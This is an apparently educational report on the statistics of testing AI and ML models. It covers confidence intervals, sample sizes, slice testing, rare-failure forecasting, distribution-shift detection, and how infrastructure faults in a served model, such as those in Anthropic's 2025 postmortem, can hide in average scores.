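The textbook formula for a 95% confidence interval is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the measured rate and n is the number of cases. It works badly for small samples and rates near 100%. If a model gets 19 of 20 cases right, the formula gives a range of 85% to 105%. If it gets all 20 right, the interval has zero width, which would mean the model is certain never to fail.

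Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested such formulas on simulated evaluations of language models. With 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time contained it only 92.5% of the time, and the share was lower still with fewer questions.

The Clopper–Pearson interval, often called the exact interval, uses the binomial distribution directly. For k correct answers out of n, its limits L and U satisfy:

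chance of k or more correct, if the true rate is L = 2.5%

chance of k or fewer correct, if the true rate is U = 2.5%

For 19 out of 20, the exact interval is 75.1% to 99.9%. With the same score of 95%, it is 83% to 99% for 40 cases and 92% to 97% for 400. Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval (76.4% to 99.1% for 19 out of 20) or a Bayesian one because the exact interval is, on average, wider than necessary, though this caution may be welcome in a safety test. Standard statistical software can calculate all three.

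Researchers often choose a sample size by deciding how wide an interval they can accept:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the expected rate and d is the margin on either side. *Diagnostic Accuracy of a Multi-Target Artificial Intelligence Service* used an expected sensitivity of 81% and a margin of 10 points, so it needed about 59 scans with a disease. With an average prevalence of 25%, that meant 236 scans in all. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Dental Expertise in Diagnosing Periapical Pathosis* used a margin of 7 points and needed 100 abnormal dental X-rays for sensitivity and 126 normal ones for specificity. Only cases with the disease count towards sensitivity, so adding normal cases would not have made the sensitivity estimate more precise.

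### No failures in n cases

Suppose the company's model drafts replies, and the company wants to know how often it tells customers that contaminated water is safe to drink. Reviewers read 300 randomly chosen replies about water quality and find no such mistake. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of this result satisfies:

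(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. With 300 clean replies, the company can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. If it sends 20,000 such replies a year, up to about 200 could still be dangerous.

The bound rises quickly if any failures appear. It is about 4.7/n after one failure and 6.3/n after two.

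These calculations assume independent cases, and emails about the same burst main are not independent. If cases come in groups of m, and r is the correlation between results within a group, a common correction is:

effective number of cases = n / [1 + (m − 1) × r]

With groups of five and a correlation of 0.5 within each group, the 300 replies give only as much information as 100 independent ones, and the bound rises to 3%. Bowyer and colleagues found that textbook intervals were unreliable for small sets of grouped questions, even when adjusted for grouping. They recommend a Bayesian model that includes the groups.

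### Enough cases for a pass mark

The water company wants to show that its model finds at least 95% of urgent emails. A model whose true sensitivity is exactly 95% would score above 95% about half the time, so the company needs a stricter rule for passing. It also wants the test to have enough power, meaning that a good model has a reasonable chance of passing.

If p₀ is the minimum sensitivity and p₁ is the sensitivity of a good model, the approximate number of urgent emails needed is:

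n = [1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

With the value 1.645, a model whose true sensitivity is only at the minimum has at most a 5% chance of passing, and 0.84 gives a power of 80%. For a minimum of 95% and a true sensitivity of 97%, n is about 630.

The exact binomial distribution gives the number of misses that the company can allow. All four plans in this table give a model at 95% sensitivity no more than a 5% chance of passing:

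| Urgent emails | Misses allowed | Chance of passing at 97% | At 98% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 17% | 30% | 55% |
| 124 | 2 | 28% | 55% | 87% |
| 260 | 7 | 48% | 85% | Over 99% |
| 630 | 22 | 80% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

A small test is no more likely than a large one to pass a bad model, but it also fails many good ones. If the company labels 59 urgent emails and the model misses one, the company needs to test more emails before it can conclude that the model is bad. It should choose the size of the larger test in advance, because adding emails until the model passes would raise the chance of passing a bad one.

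Only 4% of emails are urgent, so the company would have to read about 15,750 random emails to find 630 urgent ones. It could read far fewer by over-sampling the emails that the keyword filter flags, but it would then have to calculate the interval differently to account for the weighting. The company could also accept a weaker guarantee. Sanayei and colleagues give a sample size of 203 positive cases for showing that sensitivity is above 90% when the true value is 95%.

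### Testing many slices

A separate minimum for Welsh emails requires a much larger collection of emails. Only about 4 in every 1,000 emails are both Welsh and urgent, so the company would need roughly 50,000 emails to find 203 of them. If it doesn't have that many, it can use emails from earlier years, have staff write some, or send all Welsh emails to a person until it has better evidence.

Searching many slices for weaknesses has the same problem as trying many metrics. If a test raises a false alarm on 5% of sound slices, testing 20 independent sound slices has a 64% chance of producing at least one. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of slices. With 20 slices, the 3 in the rule of three becomes about 6, so each slice needs about twice as many error-free cases to support the same upper limit on its error rate.

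No such correction is needed if the model passes only when every slice passes, because a model with one bad slice still has to pass that slice's test. But a good model will then often fail. With 80% power in each slice, it has a 51% chance of passing three independent slices and a 1% chance of passing 20. A company with a limited budget would do better to set strict minimums for the few slices where errors do the most harm, and use the others to look for problems to follow up.

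### The Challenge Dataset

Sanayei and colleagues made these choices when they tested a commercial model on chest X-rays in Ontario in 2022. Their hospital group, Trillium Health Partners, was considering using the model to sort X-rays so that radiologists could read the abnormal ones first. The researchers defined this use, chose the conditions to cover, calculated how many images they needed for each, collected and labelled the images, and then ran the model on them.

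They expected a true sensitivity of about 95%, as the developer had reported. To have an 80% chance of showing that it was above 85%, they needed 68 abnormal images. Since about half of the hospitals' X-rays were abnormal, that meant 136 random images, and they used 250. They set lower limits for the harder categories, and these limits required fewer abnormal images: about 40 for a limit of 80%, 19 for 70% and 10 for 60%.

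The final set contained 410 images in six categories. The table splits the last category in two, and gives 95% exact intervals in brackets:

| Category | Images | Limit | Measured sensitivity | Measured specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 250 | 85% | 75.2% (66.8–82.4) | 82.9% (75.1–89.1) |
| Poor quality | 40, half of them normal | 60% | 80.0% (56.3–94.3) | 75.0% (50.9–91.3) |
| Critical findings | 40 | 80% | 52.5% (36.1–68.5) | None |
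| Unusual findings | 20 | 70% | 50.0% (27.2–72.8) | None |
| A single finding | 20 | 70% | 50.0% (27.2–72.8) | None |
| Pneumothorax with chest tube | 20 | 80% | 60.0% (36.0–80.9) | None |
| Pneumothorax without chest tube | 20 | 80% | 60.0% (36.0–80.9) | None |

The random images were enough to answer the main question. The developer's figures, 95.9% sensitivity and 93.4% specificity, are both well above the measured intervals, and the whole interval for sensitivity is below the 85% limit.

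Forty images were enough to show a serious problem with critical findings. The model caught 21 of the 40, and even the top of the interval, 68.5%, is far below the 80% limit. With only 20 images, the result for unusual findings is much less precise. The model might catch anywhere from three in ten to seven in ten of them, which rules out anything near 95.9% but just includes the 70% limit. The result for poor-quality images is even less conclusive, because the true sensitivity could be as low as 56%, which would fail the 60% limit, or as high as 94%, which would pass easily.

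The model found 12 of 20 pneumothorax cases with a chest tube and 12 of 20 without, but these groups are too small to show whether it relies on the tube. The 95% margin on the difference is about 30 percentage points either way, so a model that finds 75% of cases with a tube and 50% without could easily produce the same result. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 80% and 60%, the researchers would have needed about 80 cases in each group.

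Four of the six categories contained only abnormal images, so they provide no information about false alarms. A program that flagged every X-ray would have scored 100% on all four. Sanayei and colleagues accepted this because missed findings were their main concern. A hospital worried about false alarms would need normal images with the same complications, such as X-rays that still show a chest tube after the lung has recovered.

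The researchers also ran three models they had trained on public datasets. All three caught a smaller share of critical findings than of abnormal images in the random sample, and they and the commercial model all missed the same obvious case of air in the middle of the chest. The categories where the commercial model scored low were therefore probably hard for most models, so its low scores there don't prove that it was badly matched to Ontario. Those scores still matter to a hospital deciding whether to use the model.

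The set was about 1% of the hospital group's yearly chest X-rays. Sanayei and colleagues suggest this figure as a rule of thumb for how quickly other sites could collect cases, though nobody had checked it elsewhere. The number of cases needed depends on the pass mark and the expected performance, not on how busy a hospital is, so the 1% figure is not a rule for sample size.

### Two later local tests

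Guy's and St Thomas', a hospital trust in London, was also short of specialists' time. *Independent Evaluation of a Commercial AI Software for Incidental Findings* (2025) describes its test of software that looks for blood clots in the lungs on scans taken for other reasons. The software processed 5,042 scans and flagged 93. Two radiologists reviewed all 93 and a random 107 of the rest without knowing which ones the software had flagged, and a third settled disagreements. The researchers chose a total of 200 to balance useful statistics against the radiologists' workload.

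This design measures false alarms well because it checks every flagged scan, but it is much weaker on missed clots. To calculate results for all 5,042 scans, the researchers assumed that the software was right about every cleared scan that nobody reviewed. Even if all 107 cleared scans that were reviewed had no clots, the rule of three would only show that fewer than about 2.8% of cleared scans contained one. With 4,949 cleared scans, that allows for nearly 140 missed clots, more than the number of scans flagged.

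A larger test can compare products on each finding. *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography* (2026) ran two commercial tools on 1,707 X-rays at one hospital, using CT scans to establish the correct answers. One tool had higher sensitivity for fractures, nodules and fluid around the lungs, while the other had higher specificity for all three. A hospital choosing between them would need to know the consequences of misses and false alarms.

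### Failures too rare for any sample

Some failures are so rare that even a very large test will probably miss them. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A sample of 1 million conversations has about a 10% chance of containing one. To have a 95% chance of capturing at least one, testers would need about 30 million conversations, and they would also have to recognise the failure.

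Looking for unknown types of failure takes even more cases. Williams and colleagues had about 700,000 conversations and wanted to detect any new type of misbehaviour. They assumed that there were at most ten new types and that their review would notice any type that appeared at least ten times. They could then be 95% sure of catching every type if each occurred in at least 0.00286% of conversations, or about 1 in 35,000. The rule of three would give a limit nearly seven times lower, but it applies only to a single known type of failure that reviewers never overlook.

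Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict failures that are too rare to appear in a test. A prompt that produces a safe answer today may still have a small chance of producing a harmful one if someone sends it again. The researchers estimate this probability, p, for each prompt in the test, convert it to a score ψ = −log(−log p), and fit a straight line through the ten highest scores:

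log(1/n) = a × ψ + b

Here 1/n is the share of prompts with a score of at least ψ, and a and b are the fitted values. Extending the line gives a forecast of how risky the worst prompt will be in a much larger set of prompts than the one tested. For misuse, 86% of the forecasts that used 900 prompts to predict the risk among 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value.

A factor of ten is a wide margin for a serious harm, and the forecast depends heavily on which ten prompts score highest. It also relies on future prompts coming from the same distribution as the test prompts. If the water company later lets its model close valves or issue refunds, staff can't use old emails to estimate how often it will misuse those powers. They can write cases designed to provoke misuse, which may reveal a fault before it affects a customer, but they can't calculate a failure rate from the results.

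## Comparing training data with deployment data

Testers can also compare the inputs in a model's training data with the inputs it receives in use. This comparison doesn't require reference answers, so they can do it on stored records before release and on live records afterwards.

Suppose a hospital buys a model that uses 20 measurements, such as age, blood pressure and blood glucose, to predict which patients will need intensive care within a day. Comparing the hospital's data with the training data could show that glucose results arrive in the wrong units or that the hospital's patients are much older, but it would not show how many predictions are wrong.

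### Plain checks

Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, held seven focus groups with 37 practitioners from banks, online shops and technology firms. Faults in the data were the dominant kind of failure, and came up in six of the seven groups. Most of the faults they described need only simple checks:

| Check | What the hospital compares | Example of a fault |
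|---|---|---|
| Units | The typical value of each measurement | Glucose of 99 (mg/dL) where the model expects 5.5 (mmol/L) |
| Missing fields | The share of empty values | A failed link to the laboratory's database |
| Ranges and codes | The lowest and highest values, and the list of codes | An age of 190, or an unknown ward code |
| Freshness | The age of each value when the model uses it | Yesterday's blood pressure |
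| Predictions | The share of patients flagged | A jump from 5% to 20% |

The hospital should count missing values before any software fills them in. In their work on data faults, Leest and colleagues describe a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. If the software fails to match some users with their listening records, it fills in zeros, which makes those users look like people who have stopped listening. Counting empty fields after that step would not reveal the failed matches.

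Running many small checks produces many false alarms. One team in the focus groups reacts only when several signals change at the same time, such as the share of missing values and the distribution of predictions.

Developers often write one program to prepare the training data and another to prepare live inputs, and the two can differ. For example, the training program might average a patient's heart rate over 24 hours, while the live program averages it since midnight. To check for such differences, the hospital or vendor can run the same 500 raw records through both programs and compare the results. The values should match exactly, apart from rounding, so the comparison needs no statistics.

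The raw records must contain only what was available at the time of the prediction. The result of a blood sample taken at 8 a.m. may not be available until 10 a.m., but the stored record will include it. To reproduce such delays, Leest and colleagues cut off each stored history at the point the live software had reached.

### Testing one feature at a time

Some differences are too subtle for these checks. A two-sample test gives a p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if both datasets came from the same source. Testers commonly call a difference significant if the p-value is below 5%.

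The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares one numerical feature, such as age. For every value, testers calculate the share of each dataset at or below it. The largest gap between the two shares is D. With n independent records in one dataset and m in the other:

p ≈ 2 × exp[−2 × D² × nm / (n + m)]

Suppose the hospital compares patient ages in 1,000 training records with those in 1,000 of its own. The gap is widest at age 60, with 48% of the training patients aged 60 or younger compared with 40% of the hospital's. D is therefore 0.08, and p is about 0.3%.

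That would be significant if age were the only feature. But the hospital is testing 20 features, so the Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to 5%/20 = 0.25%, and the p-value for age is just above it. With 2,000 records in each dataset, the same difference in age would give a p-value well below the threshold.

Testers can use a chi-squared test to compare the counts for categorical variables such as the ward. Dolin and colleagues recommend the Anderson–Darling test where rare values matter, because it is better than the KS test at detecting differences in the extremes.

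### Testing whole records

Testing each feature separately misses changes in how the features relate to each other. If a software fault gave every patient somebody else's blood results, each column would still hold the same values, and no KS test would detect the fault.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole records. It uses a measure of similarity between two records, a and b, such as:

similarity(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / σ)

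Here ‖a − b‖ is the distance between the records, and σ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. Identical records have a similarity of 1, and very different ones are close to 0. The statistic is:

MMD² = average similarity within the training data + average similarity within the deployment data − 2 × average similarity between the two

If both datasets come from the same source, records are about as similar between datasets as within them, and MMD² is close to zero. If the average similarity is 0.60 within each dataset and 0.55 between them, MMD² is 0.60 + 0.60 − 2 × 0.55 = 0.10.

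To check whether 0.10 could be due to chance, testers pool the records, split them at random into two groups of the original sizes and recalculate MMD². They repeat this perhaps 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of random splits that give an MMD² of at least 0.10.

The hospital should first put its features on a common scale, because otherwise the one with the largest numbers will dominate the distance. The calculation also becomes slow for large datasets, since two sets of 10,000 records contain about 200 million pairs.

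Images and text have far too many raw features for a direct comparison to work well. Testers usually use a neural network to convert each image or text into an embedding, a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers that represents its content, and then compare the embeddings.

### Training a classifier to tell the datasets apart

If two datasets differ, a classifier may be able to learn which one a record came from. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, set out the test in five steps:

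1. Take equal numbers of training and deployment inputs, and label them 0 and 1.
2. Shuffle them and split them into two parts.
3. Train a classifier on one part to predict the label.
4. Measure its accuracy on the other part.
5. Compare this accuracy with 50%, the accuracy of guessing.

If the datasets come from the same source, accuracy on n held-out inputs varies around 50% with a standard error of √(0.25/n). With 1,000 held-out inputs, that is 1.58 percentage points. An accuracy of 55% is therefore 5/1.58 ≈ 3.2 standard errors above chance, which would happen by luck less than once in 1,000 tests.

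The chance of detecting a real difference depends on the number of held-out inputs. If the classifier's true accuracy is 50% plus ε, and testers use the 5% level, the approximate chance is:

power = Φ[(ε × √n − 0.82) / √(0.25 − ε²)]

If a classifier can tell training inputs from deployment inputs with a true accuracy of 55%, the test gives a significant result about 94% of the time with 1,000 held-out inputs, but only 26% of the time with 100. Larger differences can be detected with fewer inputs. For example, Lopez-Paz and Oquab used the test on machine-learning papers about different topics, and their neural network told the topics apart essentially every time with 138 to 394 held-out papers.

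Staff can also use the classifier to understand the difference, by reading the records it most confidently assigned to the hospital and looking for a pattern, such as a large number of patients from the kidney ward.

The records used to train the classifier can't count towards the result, so *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) concludes that the test is unsuitable for small datasets. The test also has less power because it counts each of the classifier's answers only as right or wrong.

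Testers need to remove dates, record numbers and file formats, because the classifier could use these to separate the datasets without using any information about the patients. They should also keep all of a patient's records in the same part of the split.

### Estimating label shift from predictions

Suppose the share of patients flagged by the hospital's disease classifier rises in January. If this is pure label shift, the hospital can estimate the new prevalence without labelling any cases. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes a method for doing this.

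Under label shift, sick patients look the same as before, so the classifier flags the same share of them. The same is true of healthy patients. For each possible prediction i:

share predicted as i = sum over all answers j of (chance of predicting i when the answer is j) × (share of cases whose answer is j)

Testers know the chances from the confusion matrix, a table that shows how often the model gives each prediction for each correct answer on held-out data. They can count the predictions in current use. Only the shares of the correct answers are unknown, and solving the equations gives:

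q = C⁻¹ × μ

Here μ lists the share of predictions that give each answer, C contains the probabilities from the confusion matrix, and q lists the estimated share of cases for which each answer is correct. When there are only two possible answers, this is the Rogan–Gladen formula for correcting a grader's failure rate.

The classifier from the start of the report has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. If it flags 11.6% of people in a screening programme, the estimated prevalence is (0.116 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 2%.

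With 1,000 people, the 95% margin on this prevalence estimate is about 2.5 percentage points, which makes it nearly useless. With 20,000 people, the margin is about 0.6 points, and adding people takes little work because nobody has to label them. But a larger sample doesn't reduce the uncertainty about the confusion matrix. For example, if the true specificity were 91%, the same flag rate would mean a prevalence of 3.2%.

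The method depends on three assumptions:

- The inputs typical of each answer have not changed.
- Every answer that occurs in current use also occurred in the source data.
- The model's predictions differ enough between answers for the equations to have a single solution.

The formula for estimating prevalence from the classifier's outputs assumes that the confusion matrix is invertible, which testers can check from the matrix. It also assumes that the inputs within each class are distributed as they were in training, which testers can't confirm without labels from deployment. Suppose a new scanner lowers the classifier's specificity from 90% to 85%, while sensitivity stays at 90% and prevalence at 2%. The classifier will flag 16.5% of people, and the formula will give a prevalence of 8.1%. The hospital might then prepare for an outbreak when it needed to repair or retrain the classifier.

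### Flagging single inputs

Two-sample tests compare whole datasets, while out-of-distribution detection identifies individual inputs unlike the training data, so that software can send them to a person before anyone acts on the model's answer.

Many methods use the model itself. Some flag an input if the model doesn't give any answer a high probability. Others flag it if the model's internal representation of it is far from those of the training examples.

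*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that neither approach measures whether an input comes from a different source. A model that separates cats from dogs may confidently label an aeroplane a dog because the aeroplane shares some feature that distinguishes dogs from cats. The same model may be unsure about a blurred photo of a cat, even if its training data contained many such photos. A detector that relies on the model's uncertainty would then miss the aeroplane and wrongly flag the cat.

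Researchers trained a model on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect pictures of dogs by their distance from the training examples. The AUC was 0.54, barely better than guessing, because the training had not required the model to distinguish cats from dogs. Larger models and more training data did not solve the underlying problem.

Even a perfect detector of unusual inputs would miss changes in how often ordinary inputs occur. The depot in the first section has a far larger share of night images than the training data, and the camera model is much less accurate there. But the training data included some night images, so the depot's night images may all look ordinary. A two-sample test would detect this change easily.

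A two-sample test would probably miss a single child's X-ray among 1,000 from adults, but a detector that checks each input separately might catch it. Two-sample tests also can't be run until enough inputs have arrived. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) compares both kinds of detector, but its timings leave out the time spent collecting inputs, so they understate how long a user might go without a warning.

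### The "Failing Loudly" comparison

Much current practice goes back to Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2019), in *Failing Loudly*. They took two standard image datasets, one of handwritten digits and one of small photographs, and altered the test images in various ways. For example, they added noise, rotated images or removed images of one class. They then counted how many of these shifts each method detected at the 5% level:

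| Method | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS tests on the model's output probabilities | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| KS tests on raw pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| MMD on features from an untrained neural network | 20% | 43% | 61% | Not run |
| MMD on raw pixels | 14% | 28% | 55% | Not run |
| Classifier trained to tell the datasets apart | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

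The best method overall ran a KS test on each of the model's output probabilities, with a Bonferroni correction. This is convenient because the model already produces those probabilities. The classifier did badly with 100 images or fewer but improved with more.

The size of the shift affected detection more than the choice of method did. Using KS tests on the output probabilities, Rabanser and colleagues detected 54% of large shifts from only 20 images, but needed 10,000 images to detect 54% of small ones. They tested only images, not text, so these rates are a poor guide to how many emails the water company would need.

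Researchers still use these methods as baselines. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025), for instance, compares its own method with KS tests on the inputs. Its method compares feature attributions, which are estimates of how much each feature contributed to each prediction, so a change in a feature that the model ignores should have little effect on the result.

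### Significant differences that do no harm

With enough data, even trivial differences between datasets will be statistically significant. A classifier that tells two datasets apart with 51% accuracy is 0.6 standard errors above chance with 1,000 held-out inputs and 6.3 with 100,000, although the difference between the datasets is the same in both cases.

Rabanser and colleagues found a significant difference between the official training and test sets of the handwritten digits, which developers have treated for decades as coming from one source. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right. The p-value for the sixes was 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, but the difference did not make the model less accurate. In a dataset of objects photographed from all sides, the tests easily distinguished front views from back views, again with no loss of accuracy.

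More recent work tries to detect only harmful shifts. Nguyen, Rabanser and colleagues tested 16 detection methods on 14 real shifts, using models that predict from tabular data. They counted the seven shifts that lowered accuracy by more than 4.8 percentage points as harmful. A version of MMD raised an alarm on 68–100% of batches under each harmful shift, but also on every batch under five of the seven benign shifts, including one where accuracy rose by 9.4 points.

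Their own method, CALD, briefly retrains the last part of the model to contradict its earlier predictions on the new batch while still getting a set of familiar, labelled cases right. If the new batch resembles the familiar cases, these aims conflict, and the model does worse on the familiar cases. If the batch is very different, the model can achieve both. CALD therefore raises an alarm when the model does unusually well on the familiar cases.

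The researchers tested CALD with two models. With one of them, it flagged at least 99% of batches under six of the seven harmful shifts. It left at least 76% of batches unflagged under four of the seven benign shifts, but flagged every batch under two of the other three. The researchers chose the value of one setting for each dataset using known shifted data, which a hospital would not have, though a fixed value gave similar detection rates on average.

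Methods that compare only the inputs provably cannot track harm perfectly, because inputs alone don't show where the model is wrong. Other methods therefore try to estimate the errors. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes one from 2024 that trains a second model to predict the first model's mistakes. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) presents another that tracks the error rate over time with a limit on false alarms.

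The size of the difference between training and deployment data may indicate how much it harms accuracy. *TabMF* (2026) measured the distance between training and deployment datasets in nine prediction tasks. Tasks with larger distances tended to have larger falls in accuracy (rank correlation 0.93), but nine tasks are too few to set a general threshold.

The hospital could decide in advance how large a difference it will tolerate. *USAD* (2026) suggests doing this when detecting tampered images, and raising an alarm only when the difference exceeds an acceptable range. For the classifier test, the hospital might ignore any accuracy clearly below 55%, however small the p-value.

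Labelling a few deployment cases can show whether a difference from the training data matters. Rabanser and colleagues suggest checking the model's answers on the deployment cases that a classifier most confidently told apart from the training data. If the model gets them right, the difference is probably harmless. They needed to label only 0.1% to 1% of the cases. Because these cases are not chosen at random, the model's accuracy on them is not an estimate of its accuracy in general use.

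### Failures that the comparison misses

A small difference can also be harmful. Suppose 2% of the hospital's X-rays come from a new scanner and the rest match the training data exactly. Even an ideal classifier can recognise only those 2% and has to guess on the rest. Its accuracy on balanced data is therefore 50% + 2%/2 = 51%, which a test on 1,000 images usually couldn't distinguish from chance. But the model could be wrong on every image from the new scanner. With a tolerance of 55%, the hospital would also miss this problem, so it should compare each scanner's images separately.

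Concept shift can leave the inputs unchanged. If the water company decides that low pressure now counts as urgent, no comparison of the emails will detect the change, and the model will keep labelling emails about low pressure as ordinary. Dolin and colleagues point out that tests for covariate shift assume the right answer for each input hasn't changed, and that users usually can't verify this assumption.

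A non-significant result is also weak evidence that the datasets match, because the test may have used too few cases or compared the wrong features. For example, a test that compares embeddings from a network that ignores colour would miss a fault in a camera's colour settings.

### When the developer will not share the training data

Vendors often refuse to share training data, for privacy or commercial reasons. There are several partial substitutes.

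A vendor can publish summary statistics for each feature, such as the average, range and share of missing values, without revealing individual records. Deciles, which divide the training patients into ten equal groups, are even more useful. If the oldest tenth of the training patients were over 82, and 22% of the hospital's patients are, the hospital has a much older population. Statistics for separate features don't show how the features relate to each other, so the hospital couldn't use them to detect mismatched blood results.

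For label shift, the hospital needs only the model's confusion matrix from the vendor. For a yes-or-no classifier, sensitivity and specificity provide this information, as long as the vendor reports them for the exact version and cut-off in use.

**Documentation.** A model card, a short document about a model's training and intended use, may list the scanners, age groups and countries in the training data. The hospital can check its own records against this list. But the list doesn't show how common each group was, so a model whose card lists children may have been trained on data from only a few. Teams may also make little use of model cards. Only one of the seven focus groups mentioned a model card among the information it keeps for monitoring.

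The vendor might provide a few hundred anonymised records as a reference sample, or run the comparison itself on records that the hospital sends. Otherwise, the hospital can use its own records from an earlier period when labelled cases showed that the model was performing acceptably. Leest and colleagues accept either held-out test data or data from such a period as a reference. Comparing against an earlier period shows only what has changed since then, so it will miss any mismatch between the model and the hospital that was already there.

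Nobody at the water company can inspect the language model's original training text, so the company has to use a reference sample instead. It can keep the autumn emails from its acceptance test for this purpose and train a classifier on embeddings to distinguish them from winter emails. It will probably find a difference, since customers write about frozen pipes in January. The emails that the classifier most easily recognises as winter emails are good candidates for labelling first, alongside a random sample.

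## Running the test on the system that users reach

The water company's served system is the model together with everything else involved in handling customers' emails. The emails pass through mail software, a spam filter and a routing rule, the company's software adds prompt 17, and the vendor may run the model on several kinds of hardware. This system can fail even if the model is sound. A script that sends the labelled emails straight to the model is easy to write, but it can miss such failures. For example, the mail software might cut every email off at 2,000 characters, so a long complaint that mentions brown tap water only in its last line would lose that line before reaching the model. The script would send the whole email, and the test would record a correct answer that a customer sending the same email would not get.

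### Sending the cases through the live route

A test of the served system has five steps:

1. Send each case the way a user would, which here means emailing the public address. The company can switch off the alert to the duty team, as long as everything before it stays the same and the model can't see that the email is a test.
2. Store the model version, prompt, settings and time with each output, and the server or region if the vendor reveals it. Also store the input exactly as the model received it, which would expose the missing last line.
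3. Run the cases on every variant that users may reach, such as each type of chip, cloud platform and app version.
4. Repeat the runs if the same input can give different outputs.
5. Compare the results, case by case, with those from a version that the company trusts.

Repeat runs matter because most language models choose their words partly at random. Suppose the model always sorts 80% of 400 test emails correctly and gets each of the others right half the time, so its accuracy is 90%. The variance of its score is:

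variance = (B + W/k) / n

B is the variance between emails (0.04 here), W is the average variance between runs of the same email (0.05 here), k is the number of runs per email and n is the number of emails. The standard error is 1.5 percentage points with one run per email and 1.1 with five, so repeating the runs adds only a little precision.

Repeated runs help much more when the company compares two versions on the same emails. If the same emails are hard for both versions, the variance between emails cancels out, and the variance of the difference is 2W/(kn). The standard error of the difference is then 1.6 points with one run of each version and 0.7 with five.

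Pairing also allows a simple significance test. Suppose a new version gets eight fewer emails right than the old one. If 10 emails went from right to wrong and 2 from wrong to right, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time. If 24 got worse and 16 got better, the chance would be 27%. With outputs as variable as in this example, two runs of the same version would differ on about 40 emails, so the company should run the old version twice before it attributes any changes to the new one.

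### Three faults on Anthropic's servers

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes in detail how three infrastructure faults degraded the company's Claude models in August and September 2025. Anthropic ran the models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and sold access directly and through the cloud platforms Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI.

On 5 August, Anthropic's routing software began sending about 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 by mistake to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to the way Anthropic spread requests across its servers raised that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. Follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first, so some users got one poor answer after another while others noticed nothing. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming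 tool, had at least one message misrouted. On Bedrock, the share of misrouted requests peaked at 0.18%, so testing there would have revealed little about the direct service.

A second fault began on 25 August, when Anthropic misconfigured its TPU servers. The models occasionally produced text that made no sense in context, such as Thai characters in a reply to an English question, or made obvious errors in code.

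At about the same time, engineers rewrote the code that selects each next word. They removed a workaround from December 2024, believing that they had fixed the problem behind it. The workaround had been hiding a different bug in the compiler, the program that turns code into instructions for the chip. Without it, a shortcut for finding the most probable words sometimes gave completely wrong results. Whether the bug appeared depended on unrelated factors, including whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

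Anthropic's benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and initial releases to small groups did not reveal the faults. Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so its final answers could still score well, and the evaluations were noisy. The symptoms differed between platforms, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations behind the complaints. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with the routine change made that day.

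The company corrected the routing, rolled back the other two changes and replaced the shortcut with an exact calculation. It also added a check for unexpected characters and developed evaluations that better tell working installations from broken ones. It promised to run evaluations continuously on the production systems.

### How a small share of bad requests hides in the average

A fault that affects few requests barely changes the average score:

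average drop = share of requests affected × extra failure rate on those requests

Anthropic did not publish how much more often the misrouted requests failed. If, for example, Claude normally succeeded on 90% of test cases but on only 70% of misrouted ones, its average success rate would fall by 0.16 percentage points when 0.8% of requests were misrouted, and by 3.2 points when 16% were.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of d at the 5% level, with separate cases for the old and new systems, testers need approximately this many cases for each:

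n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the normal success rate. The last row of the table allows for the higher variance at 70%, which the short formula omits.

| Share of test requests affected | Average drop | Cases for each system |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 0.16 points | About 550,000 |
| 16% | 3.2 points | About 1,400 |
| 100% | 20 points | About 60 |

Halving the affected share quadruples the number of cases needed. Even if testers ran the same cases on both systems, they would still need about 300,000 cases to test for an affected share of 0.8% when outputs vary as much as those in the email example.

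The 60 cases in the last row are enough if testers can send them all to the affected servers. A company that runs its own servers can do this by testing each type of server separately and comparing the scores. An outside customer usually can't choose the server, but can start a new session for each case. If 0.8% of sessions go to a faulty server, the customer needs about 375 sessions for a 95% chance of reaching one. A customer who sent all the cases in one sticky session would probably never reach a faulty server.

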